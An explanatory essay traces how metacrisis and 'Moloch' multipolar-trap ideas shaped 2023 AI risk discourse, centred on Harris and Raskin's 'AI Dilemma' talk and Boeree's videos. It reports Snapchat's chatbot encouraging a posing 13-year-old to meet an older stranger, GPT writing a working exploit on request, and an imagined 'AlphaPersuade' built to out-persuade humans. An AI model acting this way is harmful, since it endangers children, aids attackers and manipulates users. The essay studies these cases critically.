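# How metacrisis framing entered mainstream AI risk discourse in 2023

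## What the metacrisis account claims, and who taught it before 2023

Metacrisis is the claim that many global dangers, including climate change, nuclear war, political polarization and the risks of artificial intelligence, are symptoms of a few shared causes, so treating them one by one fails. For years, people discussed the idea mainly on podcasts, at conferences and in small research groups. In 2023 a few speakers used it, or similar ideas, to explain AI development to a much larger audience. The main ones were Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, an American nonprofit, and Liv Boeree, a former poker player who makes videos about game theory. They described AI companies as being in a race that none could leave on its own, and they attributed the danger more to the competition than to anyone's intentions.

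The version they knew comes mostly from Daniel Schmachtenberger, an independent thinker who helped found the Consilience Project, which publishes essays on how societies reason and govern themselves. He has taught the account mainly in long interviews, so it has no canonical text, and its parts vary from one telling to the next.

### Three causes

Schmachtenberger calls an underlying cause that keeps producing catastrophic risks a "generator function". The most compact list of them accompanies a podcast episode of June 2021, the Center for Humane Technology's *A Problem Well-Stated Is Half-Solved with Daniel Schmachtenberger* (2021), and has three entries:

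- Rivalrous dynamics: contests such as arms races, or the overuse of a shared pasture or fishery, in which one party gets ahead at the expense of others or of what they hold in common.
- The "subsuming of our substrate": using up whatever a society rests on. The biosphere is the obvious case, and Schmachtenberger adds human attention.
- Exponential technology: technology that helps to make better versions of itself, so that its power grows at an accelerating rate.

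The Center uses elephant poaching to illustrate why piecemeal repair fails. A crackdown that ignores the poachers' hunger may push them towards even more endangered animals. Similarly, fact-checking may reduce misinformation but deepen polarization.

The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 7*, from about 2019, explains the mechanism more fully, starting with biology. Lions and gazelles both improve through slow genetic change, so a slightly faster lion soon faces slightly faster gazelles, and neither side gains a lasting advantage. Tools broke that balance, because people can redesign a weapon or a net within a generation, faster than their prey can adapt. Schmachtenberger often compares an orca, which catches one tuna at a time and usually misses, with a boat whose mile-long drift net takes the whole school. Human groups copy one another's tools quickly, but this only makes all sides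 more powerful while the planet stays the same size. He summarizes the argument as "Rivalrous dynamics multiplied by exponential tech self terminate" in Sustainable Human's *How Not to Go Extinct*, and more bluntly as "exponential suck is existential" on the podcast Future Thinkers.

The list has varied. Show notes for another interview, *Daniel Schmachtenberger — the only way we'll have a future*, trace all human-made existential risks to two generator functions. Schmachtenberger gave Rutt three, but they differed from the Center's. He described exponential technology as a multiplier of rivalry, and the remaining function was that breaking things is easier than building them. He connected this to the difficulty of foresight, since inventing a technology takes far less work than finding out what else it will do. The internal combustion engine, for example, rid cities of horse manure but brought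 oil wars and climate change.

The changes to the list matter because Schmachtenberger told Rutt that one could prove that every catastrophic risk results from the three functions, though the proof would take longer than they had. This is hard to prove when the number and content of the functions change, and the categories are so wide that almost any human-made disaster would fit one of them. The more modest claim that competition becomes more dangerous as the competitors grow more powerful does not need the list to be complete, and it applies most directly to companies building AI.

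### Self-termination and the three attractors

According to the Center's summary of his view, any civilization that leaves the generator functions alone will "inexorably self-terminate". Schmachtenberger explained the term in a 2021 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. A system self-terminates when it wears down what it depends on. For example, a growing island population that consumes resources faster than they regrow will do well for a time and then collapse.

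Such collapses are common in history, but until the mid-twentieth century they were local, and an empire could fall while its neighbours carried on. The atomic bomb let people ruin the whole world at once. The great powers responded with what Schmachtenberger loosely calls the Bretton Woods order, after the 1944 agreements on international finance. He includes in it the United Nations, dense trade that made war unprofitable, and mutually assured destruction, the knowledge that each nuclear superpower could destroy the other even after being struck first. He grants that this order kept the superpowers from fighting each other directly for about 75 years.

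He gives two reasons why it will not keep working. First, deterrence is fairly stable between two parties with one kind of weapon, but there are now eight or nine nuclear states, and drones and engineered organisms are coming within reach of small groups. A victim may not know whom to retaliate against. Second, the trade that kept the peace depended on economic growth, and the planet limits how much the use of materials can grow.

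He sees civilization drifting towards one of two "attractors", a term from dynamical systems for a state that a system tends to move towards. One is chaos, in which governments fail to check markets and technologies. His example is regulatory failure in the West. The other is oppression, in which the state controls citizens closely enough to prevent catastrophe. His example is China's digital authoritarianism. He calls a future that avoids both the third attractor. The Center summarises it as a public "comprehensively educated and enabled by humane technology", and as a new cultural Enlightenment.

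One part of his talk published as Conversational Leadership's *In Search of the Third Attractor (part 2)* is headed "Benevolent Dictatorship Doesn't Work". His reason, which he had already given Rutt, was that a dictator stays in power only by satisfying the people one step below, who must satisfy the people below them, so the ruler never gets to act for everyone.

The third attractor is the least developed part of the account, which describes a goal but says little about how to reach it. Rutt, a sympathetic host, called the plan a very rough sketch. When he pressed for a structure, Schmachtenberger replied that he knew of no model that would work as long as private property existed. Many people who find the diagnosis persuasive will not accept his remedy, and they don't have to, because the diagnosis does not depend on it.

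### The multipolar trap

Rivalry has the most exact theory of the three causes. A multipolar trap is a situation in which many actors each do what benefits them individually, and everyone ends up worse off than if they had all held back. Schmachtenberger uses the term for arms races, overused commons and races to the bottom. His examples for Rutt included loggers who cut down trees faster than they need the timber because a rival will otherwise cut them down, and countries that build AI weapons because another country has.

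Two actors are enough to show how it works. Suppose two AI labs each choose either to be careful, testing their systems thoroughly before release, or to rush. The numbers below show how well each lab does (higher is better).

| | Lab B is careful | Lab B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Lab A rushes** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

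If lab B is careful, lab A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by rushing. A therefore does better to rush whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both rush and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been careful.

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise even when neither lab is greedy or foolish and both can see the outcome coming. A bare promise does not help, because if B promises to be careful and A believes it, A still gains by rushing. Changing the payoffs does help. Suppose a regulator imposes a fine of *f* on any lab that rushes. Against a careful rival, rushing now brings 4 − *f*, compared with 3 for being careful. Against a rushing rival, it brings 2 − *f*, compared with 1. If *f* is greater than 1, care is the better choice in both cases, so both labs choose it and neither pays the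 fine. Different payoffs would make a different game, and people disagree about which ones describe AI development.

The table shows the trap as a single decision, but Schmachtenberger often has in mind a slower process in which careful people lose influence without changing their minds. He told Fridman that those who look hard at the risks and go slowly are less likely to reach positions of power, because others get to market first and leave the public to deal with the consequences. The Wider Angle's *Metacrisis*, an overview of the term's history, applies this to AI, describing how a company with a culture of wisdom and good safety governance loses market share to one devoted to fast innovation. On this reading, one lab's decision to become more careful achieves little, because that lab soon loses its influence.

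A government can fine whoever rushes, and Schmachtenberger accepts that this is a main justification for having states, but he doubts that they can still do it. Regulated firms can fund the careers and campaigns of the people who write and enforce the rules. No authority has the power over countries that a government has over firms, least of all over countries with nuclear weapons.

Rutt tested the argument with a carbon tax. A country that taxes carbon could put an equivalent tariff on imports from countries that don't, so that free riders pay anyway. Schmachtenberger answered that other countries would keep buying the untaxed goods, the free rider would keep growing, and voters in the taxing country would demand repeal. This is a plausible account of how such a policy might fail, but it doesn't establish his opening claim that reform of this kind is impossible in principle. Rutt had also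 raised the work of Elinor Ostrom, the political scientist who documented communities that manage shared resources successfully. Her cases show that some groups escape such traps without first changing the basis of civilization.

### Where Moloch comes from

Schmachtenberger did not coin the term "multipolar trap". The blogger Scott Alexander popularised it in his July 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch", which also gave the trap its best-known personification, Moloch, a god associated with child sacrifice in the Hebrew Bible. The poet Allen Ginsberg had used the name in the second part of "Howl", which he wrote in 1954 and 1955. He chose it after a night on peyote when the front of a San Francisco hotel looked to him like the face of a child-eating demon. Ginsberg's Moloch represents industrial civilization, including its money, armies, prisons and machinery. The linguist Mark Liberman, who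 traced the name back through Alexander in Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* (2025), counted 39 uses of it in that part of the poem.

Alexander read the poem as an answer to the question of who keeps things the way they are if everyone hates them. He rejected the common reading that Moloch is simply capitalism, and worked through fourteen cases that range from arms races and polluted lakes to cancer cells and the United States Congress. In each case, people competing for one thing get a chance to gain an edge by giving up something else they value, and those who take it displace those who do not. Once everyone has taken it, nobody is ahead and the sacrificed value is gone, even if nobody wanted this result. Alexander spoke of Moloch as an agent to show how little the system resembles one.

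He also listed what holds the process back: spare resources, physical limits, the need of firms and politicians to please customers and voters, and coordination through laws and customs. He feared that technology would weaken all of these. The blog Nintil's *slaying alexanders moloch* replied that he was too pessimistic. His pessimism does rest on an assumption of nearly perfect competition, in which any actor who refuses to make a sacrifice loses to one who makes it, and few real contests are that competitive.

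Alexander wrote for the rationalist community, a largely online group concerned with clear reasoning and, early on, with the danger that a superintelligent machine might destroy humanity. Schmachtenberger's other main source was earlier work on the metacrisis. According to The Wider Angle, the Club of Rome, an international think tank, wrote of a "meta-system of problems" in 1970, and two economists used "meta-crisis" for a common origin of global crises in 2011. The word caught on in about 2015 among scholars working on integral theory and critical realism, two attempts at a philosophy that spans the sciences and inner life. They emphasized culture, psychology and meaning. Schmachtenberger shifted the emphasis to incentives, arguing that wiser people will still lose to less scrupulous ones if the competition itself doesn't change. The Wider Angle suggests that Alexander's essay probably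 shaped this shift, and notes that Schmachtenberger refers to Moloch in one of his earliest YouTube videos, from 2020. He had already discussed multipolar traps with Rutt by then.

The two men differ most over the solution, including AI's role in it. Alexander hoped for a machine so far ahead of everyone else that it could permanently end all competition. If it shared human values, those values would be safe; several such machines competing with each other would be the worst case. Schmachtenberger told Fridman that many of the smartest people working on the problem believe humanity is lost without a "benevolent AI singleton", meaning one AI that rules everything, but that his own answer had "more to do with love" and with better ways for people to coordinate. In his account, AI mostly adds power to contests already under way. A reader of Alexander might therefore want one well-meaning builder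 to get far ahead, while a follower of Schmachtenberger would expect that ambition to give everyone else another reason to hurry.

### The link to the Center for Humane Technology

Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, co-founded the Center and hosts its podcast with Raskin. Before 2023 its subject was social media. On *What's Really Driving Global Problems in the World Today?*, its page for the unedited version of the June 2021 episode, the Center was still asking for help turning the "massive momentum" of *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix documentary about social media, into lasting change.

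Schmachtenberger offered this campaign a wider theory. The Center introduced his episode by asking whether addiction, disinformation, polarization and climate change, all earlier topics of the podcast, were symptoms of one "meta-crisis". His account of Facebook suited the Center's concerns. He told Fridman that the company set out to connect people and let them tag photographs, but it earned more from advertising the longer people stayed on the site, and its software learned which posts held them longest. The result, he said, damaged democracy, though nobody had planned that.

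On both pages for the episode, the Center described Schmachtenberger as "a friend and mentor of Tristan Harris" and said the episode introduced "key frames we look forward to using in future episodes". It also invited listeners to a discussion with the two men that July. Later in 2021, Harris and Schmachtenberger appeared together on episode 1736 of The Joe Rogan Experience, the most popular podcast in the United States.

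The Center's own words are good evidence that Harris knew the framework and intended to use it well before he became known for warning about AI. They are weaker evidence of where any particular later argument came from, since the idea of an arms race is widely used. AI was also a minor part of the account at that time. The Center's 2021 summary lists nuclear states, non-state groups with catastrophic weapons and ecological limits as the pressing dangers, and does not mention AI. Schmachtenberger had mentioned AI to Rutt as one hazard among many.

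Events inside the industry brought it to the forefront. Harris later told the interviewer Chris Williamson that people in the major AI labs had called him in January 2023 to say that the "arms race dynamic was out of control", according to a transcript by The Singju Post. By March he and Raskin were giving a talk called "The AI Dilemma".

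## The "AI Dilemma" talk of March 2023

Harris himself gave the fullest accounts of the talk's origins, three years later. In March 2026 he told Nate Hagens, host of the podcast The Great Simplification, that people inside the AI labs had called both him and Raskin in January 2023. The callers said that a large jump in capabilities was coming, meaning GPT-4, the large language model that OpenAI released two months later. They wanted Harris to alert the public and the institutions in Washington.

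Harris says he was not following AI closely and asked why the many people already working on AI safety didn't have it under control. In an April 2026 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said this was because their policy papers had not led to action. He had also been sceptical of worries about AI. At an effective altruism conference in about 2015, he was frustrated that people worried about a future runaway AI when he thought social media already was one. He now says he was wrong about AI, but he kept the comparison with social media, and the talk's argument depends on it.

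Harris and Raskin interviewed about a hundred people in the field, turned what they heard into slides and presented them in New York, Washington and San Francisco. They invited their most senior contacts, including national security officials, White House staff and journalists. Records from closer to the events support this part of the story. The Center for Humane Technology's podcast page *The AI Dilemma*, dated 24 March 2023, describes showings in the three cities to heads of institutions and major media organizations. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of Bruce Reed, then White House deputy chief of staff, reports that he hosted Harris and colleagues from the Center at the White House that spring.

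The only evidence for the calls is Harris's account, and he has not named the callers. An undated retrospective, Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma*, says the insiders made contact in the spring of 2023, but the two men were already giving the talk in early March, so January is more plausible.

The best-known version of the talk is from a private gathering of technologists and decision-makers in San Francisco on 9 March 2023, five days before GPT-4 came out. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak introduced the speakers, who talked for about an hour.

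### Three rules and two contacts

Raskin began with what he liked about the technology. According to the transcript at The Singju Post, he had worked since 2017 on using AI to translate animal communication, and he had used ChatGPT to build himself a Spanish tutor in about 15 minutes. He and Harris objected to how companies were releasing the technology. Harris then cited a survey in which, he said, half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance that humans would go extinct because they failed to control AI. He said nobody would board a plane if half its engineers saw the same chance of it crashing. Critics later disputed his use of the survey.

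Next came three rules of technology, which carry the rest of the argument:

1. Whoever invents a new technology uncovers a new class of responsibilities.
2. If the technology confers power, it starts a race.
3. If the participants do not coordinate, the race ends in tragedy.

Raskin illustrated the first rule with the right to privacy, which American law lacked until mass-produced cameras went on sale and the lawyer Louis Brandeis had to invent it more or less from scratch. He added to the third rule that no single player can stop the race.

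The second and third rules compress the multipolar trap into two sentences and lose some precision. Almost any useful technology gives someone power, and many such technologies have not ended in tragedy. The rules also omit that each lab gains by rushing even when the other is careful, which is what makes the two-lab example a trap. They work better as a description of one kind of case than as laws. The condition in the third rule is still important because it turned a gloomy forecast into a request for an agreement.

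Harris's main example was social media, which he called humanity's "first contact" with AI. Social media platforms use AI to pick which post or video a person sees next. Raskin called this "curation AI", as opposed to the "creation AI" of the second contact, which writes text and makes images. According to Harris, engineers set curation AI to maximize engagement, which looked harmless, but competition for attention then drove the companies into a "race to the bottom of the brainstem". He said that "humanity lost" in this first contact, and he listed the unintended results as addiction, polarization, the sexualization of children, fake news and the breakdown of democracy.

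He described social media in three layers. The surface layer was its promises, which he accepted as true, that people would have a voice and small businesses would find customers. The second was familiar complaints about addiction or disinformation. The third was the race for attention, which produced those complaints. He then described language models the same way. The promises were faster work and scientific discoveries, the complaints were about bias and lost jobs, and the deepest layer was a set of growing capabilities that companies were rushing to deploy.

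His argument about timing depended on what he called entanglement. Once teenagers' friendships, journalism and election campaigns all run through a platform, a government can no longer restrain it without disrupting them too. He argued that this had already happened with social media, so the time to act on language models was before people came to depend on them.

### Why they thought this technology was different

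In the long middle part of the talk, Raskin explained that the transformer, a design published in 2017, had let researchers treat images, sound, computer code and even brain scans as kinds of language and predict the missing pieces of each. Fields that used to have separate textbooks had merged, he said, so an advance in one now helped all the others. He and Harris named the new systems "Gollems", after the clay figure of Jewish folklore that comes to life, but said they did not mean that the systems had minds or goals.

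Harris and Raskin chose examples meant to move the audience as well as inform it. Software could continue a person's speech from a three-second recording, which would help a criminal impersonate someone's child on the phone. Raskin had pasted code from an email server into GPT, asked for a program to exploit its weaknesses, and got one that worked. Models gained abilities such as arithmetic as they grew, and nobody could predict when. They could also help improve themselves, for instance by generating text for their own training. "Nukes don't make stronger nukes," Raskin said, whereas AI makes stronger AI. Harris called AI "an arms race to strengthen every other arms race", because it would help people already competing over weapons or anything else.

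Raskin also cited a 2021 forecast. Professional forecasters, with a share of $30,000 in prize money at stake, predicted that AI would reach 52 percent on a test of competition mathematics within four years. It passed 50 percent in less than a year. This is the best support for urgency in the technical part of the talk, because it compares a dated prediction with a result and the forecasters had a reason to be accurate.

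### The race to deploy

Harris told the audience that the talk was about a handful of companies pushing AI systems into the world as fast as they could, not about chatbots, biased software, AI art or lost jobs. He showed that Facebook had taken four and a half years to reach 100 million users, Instagram two and a half years, and ChatGPT two months. Microsoft had just put its chatbot into the Windows 11 taskbar. Harris said that 30 people were building AI systems for each one working on safety, and that most of the important research had moved from universities to companies, the only ones that could pay for the computers.

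In the first contact, companies had competed for attention. Raskin predicted that the second would bring a "race to intimacy", won by the company whose chatbot became a person's closest companion. Harris pointed to Replika, a company that sells artificial friends. Raskin also imagined a system called AlphaPersuade, after AlphaGo, the program that became the best Go player in the world partly by playing itself. Two copies would repeatedly try to get each other to speak well of a secret topic, until they could out-persuade any human. He thought it could be built with existing technology.

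Their most concrete example was Snapchat, an app popular with teenagers, which had recently added a chatbot based on ChatGPT. Raskin had tested it that day, posing as a 13-year-old about to go on a trip with a much older stranger. The chatbot was encouraging throughout and never warned of any danger. Harris said Snapchat had added the chatbot because it would otherwise lose to competitors. The test is good evidence that the company released the chatbot without catching an obvious danger to children. It is weaker evidence that competition was the reason, since a company can be careless without a rival, and Harris offered nothing from inside Snapchat about why it released the chatbot when it did.

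### Nuclear weapons and *The Day After*

In the last part of the talk, on how to get out of the race, Harris offered nuclear weapons as a hopeful precedent. In 1944, he said, a scientist on the Manhattan Project would have expected either the end of the world or a bomb in every country. Yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and governments signed treaties to limit testing. He compared the public release of AI to testing bombs above ground. He admitted that AI was much harder to control, since building a bomb takes uranium and AI is more like calculus, which is available to everyone.

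That admission is in tension with his other claim that only a few very rich companies could afford to develop the leading models. If that claim is right, those companies could agree on when to release them, much as a few governments agreed on testing. But a leak that Raskin described suggests such an agreement might not last. Facebook had offered a model to researchers in late February, and within days someone had posted it online for anyone to use.

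The talk's model for changing minds was *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about the effects of nuclear war on people in Kansas. About 100 million Americans watched it, Harris said, and Soviet television showed it in 1987. A live discussion among officials, scientists and writers followed the American broadcast. Raskin wanted the heads of the main AI labs, leading safety researchers and civic figures to hold a similar discussion about AI on national television. Harris objected to letting five people at five companies decide for everybody.

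In his April 2026 interview, Harris went further and linked the film to arms control. He recalled that Ronald Reagan had written of feeling depressed after seeing it, and said that the director received a White House note suggesting the film had helped, around the time of Reagan's 1986 summit with Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik. Reagan's reaction makes some influence plausible, but the note is weak evidence of what caused the summit. The Soviet broadcast of the film came after the summit.

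### What they asked for

Harris said that he had asked all the leading AI safety people he knew what would help most, and that they wanted companies to slow the public deployment of large language models. Companies could continue research and build new models, but before releasing one they would have to show that it was safe, as makers of drugs and aircraft do. Raskin relayed proposals that companies should also check who their customers are before giving them access to a new model, and that they should be liable for harm if a model leaks and someone misuses it.

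Of the proposals, liability fits the trap best. Having to pay for damage would work like the fine in the two-lab example, if the expected cost were high enough. The general request for a "negotiated agreement" includes no such penalty, so a lab that promised to wait would still gain by releasing first. An agreement about deployment would at least be much easier to check than one about research inside a lab, because rivals can easily see when a lab has broken it.

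The request also covers only part of the danger the talk began with. Slower release would give more time to deal with scams, fake voices and manipulative companions. But the survey question was about losing control of AI, which could happen in a lab that had released nothing. If companies kept doing research as fast as before, the race would continue in their labs.

Harris expected the objection that slowing down would hand victory to China, and he and Raskin gave several answers:

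- Careless deployment is itself a way to lose, because it divides a society and weakens its democracy, as they believed social media had done.
- The Chinese government considered language models unsafe, since it could not control what they would say about subjects such as Tiananmen Square, and it was not releasing them to its own population.
- Chinese developers often followed American ones and learned from models that American companies had made public, so fewer releases would slow China too.
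- American export controls were already holding back China's progress on advanced AI, and research in the United States could go on at full speed.

The third answer is the strongest because it gives a reason why the United States would lose less by holding back than it seems. It is a better argument against releasing model weights, the files that let anyone run a model, than against offering a chatbot that runs on a company's own servers. The second answer depended on a policy that Beijing could change. Together, the answers rest on the premise that the United States should stay ahead, so companies would stop racing each other to release products while the country kept competing with China in research.

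### What came from metacrisis thought

In the recording, neither speaker mentioned Schmachtenberger or used the words "metacrisis", "Moloch" or "multipolar trap". His influence shows in one technical term and in the structure of the argument. Raskin said that anyone who tackled addiction, disinformation and mental health separately would be "playing whack-a-mole" and would never reach the "generator functions", a term he did not define. The Center had made the same point in 2021, using elephant poaching as its example. Its podcast episode *What Do We Mean by Human Tech?* (2026) still opens with Whac-A-Mole and proposes going to the root of the problems instead.

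The references to Bretton Woods are stronger evidence of Schmachtenberger's influence. Harris and Raskin both named it alongside the United Nations as an institution that people had created to survive the nuclear age, and Harris said it made the world "positive sum" so that countries would not fight. Schmachtenberger uses the name in the same loose way. The actual agreements concerned finance and were reached a year before the first atomic bomb test, so few people would connect them with nuclear weapons without having heard him do it.

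Other parts of the talk are close to his account but not unique to it. Harris's remark about an arms race that strengthens all other arms races resembles the idea that exponential technology multiplies rivalry. The Center for Humane Technology had also applied the theory of traps to technology companies elsewhere. An entry in its podcast list describes social media companies as stuck in "classic multipolar traps" because they must compete for attention.

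Harris and Raskin set aside what they called the "AGI apocalypse", in which an AI surpasses humans, improves itself and carries out a badly chosen wish with disastrous results. Raskin called this a real concern but said it was not what they had come to talk about. This made the talk easier to accept for people who found superintelligence far-fetched, although the extinction survey, which Harris brought up twice, was about that same risk. They also didn't mention self-termination or a third attractor. They proposed ordinary regulation, such as slower releases, liability and safety tests, rather than a redesign of civilization.

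Harris and Raskin used the history of the postwar order as proof that people had faced such a danger before and built institutions that worked. Schmachtenberger describes the same order to explain why it is failing, and he doubts that states can still restrain powerful competitors. A listener who accepted Harris and Raskin's diagnosis could immediately support a law that someone who took Schmachtenberger's full account seriously would expect to fail.

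### Does the social media precedent support the prediction?

The talk's forecast about language models relies mainly on the precedent of social media. That precedent supports the forecast only if competition for attention caused the harms Harris listed, and if language models resemble social media in whatever way led to those harms.

Harris and Raskin treated the first point as known. The YouTube page for the talk, Center for Humane Technology's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), lists about twenty sources on subjects from brain scans to Wi-Fi signals, but none is a study of how social media affected its users or politics. Their New York Times essay of the same month does link to Wall Street Journal reports that Facebook knew from its own research that it encouraged division and that Instagram harmed teenage girls. More recently, according to a listing for Center for Humane Technology's *Spotlight*,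 juries in California and New Mexico found Meta and Google liable for addictive, harmful products and for failing to protect children. These sources make a fair case that social media harmed young users, but they do not establish the much larger claim that it broke democracy.

Harris gave too little attention to his own concession that second-contact AI is "not even optimizing for anything particularly". In his account, social media caused harm because it pursued one measurable goal, engagement, at the expense of everything else. If language models have no such goal, that explanation doesn't apply to them. Most of the dangers on his list, including scams, blackmail and attacks on computer systems, come from people misusing a capable tool. These dangers may be serious, and the pressure to release quickly may make them worse, but the history of news feeds is of little use in understanding them.

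The comparison with social media is more useful for understanding the race to intimacy. A company that earns more when people spend longer with its chatbot has the same reason to make it hard to leave as Facebook had with its feed. In April 2026 Harris blamed the arms race for teenage suicides and "AI psychosis", saying that companies were competing to exploit human attachment. Imran Ahmed, head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against disinformation, gave a similar warning at a conference in Cambridge that month, according to The Star's *AI chatbots offer children harm as if it were help, says activist* (2026). He also pointed out a difference: "Social media broadcasts to billions, AI whispers to one". A chatbot can harm a lonely child in much the same way as an addictive feed, but it would have to affect a whole society differently, because its users don't all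 see and argue over the same posts.

Harris believes his record justifies the wider forecast. In the same April 2026 interview, he quoted the investor Charlie Munger's remark that whoever sees the incentives can see the outcome, and said of social media that "literally everything that we said was going to happen happened". He then softened this to a claim to have got the direction right. Incentives are a good guide to the direction in which a company will take its product, but a weaker guide to how hard customers, courts and governments will push back, or how bad the result will be.

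Social media is also only one case, and Harris chose it after it had gone badly. The drug and aircraft industries, which he cited as models of careful testing, were competitive too. The United States did not require drug makers to show that new products were safe until 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed about a hundred people. By then, drugs were already a large part of ordinary life. Entanglement therefore makes reform slower and harder but does not prevent it, and the verdicts against Meta and Google are further evidence of this.

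So the precedent gives good reason to expect that companies will release chatbots early and design some of them to keep users engaged. It gives very little support for what Harris called "reality collapse" or for Raskin's prediction that 2024 would be "the last human election". Those claims need evidence about language models themselves.

### From private showings to a mass audience

Harris and Raskin took the argument to NBC Nightly News with Lester Holt on 22 March 2023, before the recording of their talk was public. Harris compared the launch of ChatGPT to a starting gun, and said that the race to deploy becomes a "race to recklessness" because companies cannot move that fast and also get it right. Holt asked whether it was realistic to expect a chief executive to pause. Harris agreed that it was unrealistic to ask one company, and said that all of them had to come together, as countries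 had over nuclear tests. He explained the trap, and why one company cannot escape it alone, without using the theory's terms.

The broadcast also included the extinction survey, and WilliamKiely's *Transcript* (2023), posted on a forum the next day, gives the share of researchers as "nearly half". Harris also appeared on Fox News's Brian Kilmeade Show that week (Hummel, *The Unregulated Dangers of A.I*, 2023), so the message reached conservative listeners from the start.

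Two more versions came out on 24 March. The Center's podcast carried the talk itself as episode 65, and the New York Times ran an essay by Harris, Raskin and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the author of *Sapiens*. The essay's online headline, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, refers to the film *The Matrix* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023). Its print headline was "If We Don't Master A.I., It Will Master Us".

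The essay repeated the plane analogy, the two contacts and the answer about China. Its new argument, which Raskin had credited to Harari in the talk, was that language is the operating system of human culture, so a machine that masters language can manipulate law, religion and politics. The talk's claim about the last human election was softened to say that by 2028 humans might no longer run the American presidential race. The essay left out generator functions and Bretton Woods. On the race, it kept only a demand that competition for the market should not set the speed of deployment, and a call for time to upgrade "our 19th-century institutions". Harari and colleagues also wrote of an "alien intelligence" that might master humanity, which brought back some of the fear that Harris and Raskin had set aside in San Francisco.

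The video of the talk went onto YouTube on 5 April, according to the stored page and the Center for Humane Technology's media list, though some accounts say 13 April. The Center asked viewers to call their political representatives and press for hearings on AI risk. *Spotlight* (2023), a 22-minute podcast episode on the three rules, came out on 6 April.

The stored page shows 3,390,320 views for the talk, and the Center gives 3.6 million in its retrospective, but neither count is dated. Both figures count views rather than viewers, and many people will not have watched the whole hour. For comparison, Wozniak credited *The Social Dilemma* with an audience of 100 million. The Center also says the talk brought concepts such as "the AI race" into mainstream conversation, but this is its assessment of its own work.

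Harris and Raskin went on giving the talk to influential audiences that year. The events company Summit recorded a version at its Summit at Sea gathering in May and published it as *Center for Humane Technology Co-Founders Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin*. The 2023 Aspen Ideas Festival included the talk in its programme as *The A.I. Dilemma*, and Raskin took it to DWeb Camp, a June meeting in California for people who want a less centralized web. The third rule appeared in the headline of a Fox Business item on 15 September, which the Center for Humane Technology lists on its *In the Press* page. The item reported a warning that the AI race would "end in tragedy" if Washington did not act.

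## Liv Boeree's Moloch videos and TED talk

Harris and Raskin explained the trap without using its technical name, while Liv Boeree put Moloch in her titles and taught the idea through everyday cases before applying it to AI labs. She told the cardiologist Eric Topol, in his podcast episode *Liv Boeree*, that she had a physics degree and student debt when she learned poker on a television game show in 2005. She won a European Poker Tour title and a World Series of Poker bracelet, and retired from professional play in 2019.

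Boeree took the subject of Moloch from Scott Alexander's essay. In Clearer Thinking's *Win-Win vs. Moloch, the many-headed monster that may consume us all* (2023), an interview with Spencer Greenberg, she said the essay had inspired her to start making videos and that it helps to have "a bad guy with a name and a face".

### Beauty filters and news

Boeree's first film on the subject, "Moloch: The Beauty Wars", grew out of her own attempt to build a following on Instagram, as she recounted in Hear This Idea's *Liv Boeree on Healthy vs Unhealthy Competition*. She used beauty filters, software now usually based on AI that subtly changes the face in a photograph. The filtered pictures got more likes, but they made her dislike the originals, and her followers were comparing themselves with a face that didn't exist. Other influencers told her the filters made them feel terrible too. They would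 all have been better off if they had stopped together, but they were competing for the same followers.

This is the same trap the two labs face, with many more players. Suppose a user gains attention worth *b* from a filter, taken from everyone else, and loses self-respect worth *c*. If a share *s* of her rivals use filters, she gets *b*(1 − *s*) − *c* by using one and −*bs* by refusing. The difference is *b* − *c* whatever the others do. So if *b* is greater than *c*, everyone uses a filter, the advantage cancels out, and each person ends up with −*c* instead of the 0 they would have had if nobody had used one.

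"Moloch: The Media Wars" is about news. Boeree outlined her case to Greenberg, saying that a few large companies used to dominate the news, but then the internet let anyone publish and competition for attention became much fiercer. Headlines that make people angry attract the most attention, so outlets use them to keep up with their rivals. The news fits the model less neatly than filters do, because an outlet that enrages its readers may keep them even after its rivals copy it, and some outlets make their money from readers who will pay for accuracy.

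In a video description, Boeree lists the two films as part of a series on "game theory, civilizational risk, and Moloch", which also includes a long conversation with Schmachtenberger. She was explaining Moloch to a large audience by August 2022, when she appeared on the Lex Fridman Podcast. According to its chapter list, the episode spends about half an hour on Moloch and about ten minutes on AI.

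### Healthy and unhealthy competition

Boeree told Greenberg that competition is healthy when each player's incentives are aligned with the good of the whole, and unhealthy when they are not. In her example, social media companies compete unhealthily when they try to be the most addictive, but the same commercial pressure would do good if they competed to explain complicated subjects well. Her other examples of healthy competition were the Olympics and the rival teams of physicists who raced to find the Higgs boson.

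Greenberg pointed out that the Olympics also show how a good contest can go bad, because athletes have a strong incentive to take banned drugs. Boeree added that uncertainty makes this worse. If a runner thinks each of 30 rivals has a 5 percent chance of cheating, and the rivals decide independently, the chance that at least one is cheating is about 79 percent (1 − 0.95³⁰). With five rivals, it is about 23 percent. She and Greenberg agreed that reliable testing, heavy penalties, a governing body, and ways for competitors to prove that they will keep a promise all help.

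Her definition requires a judgement about what is good for the whole, and she admitted that this takes moral philosophy. Few people would defend a contest in beauty filters, but many would defend a fast race to build AI that cures diseases. Boeree partly agreed with them, telling Topol that more competition would be welcome if powerful AI were trivially easy to align with human interests, because the benefits would arrive sooner. Her case about AI therefore rests on the claim that making these systems safe is hard and takes time that a race does not allow, which game theory cannot establish.

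### From filters to AI labs

Boeree moved on to AI in Future of Life Institute's *Liv Boeree on Moloch, Beauty Filters, Game Theory, Institutions, and AI* (2023), a podcast published on 16 March, two days after GPT-4 came out. The institute is a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks. The episode's timestamps follow the order of her teaching, with Moloch first, beauty filters after four minutes, then scientific citations and institutions, and AI after half an hour. Beauty filters, her opening example, were topical. Two weeks earlier, Meyer (2023) had reported in *Psychological warfare* "an outpouring of horror" at Bold Glamour, a new TikTok filter.

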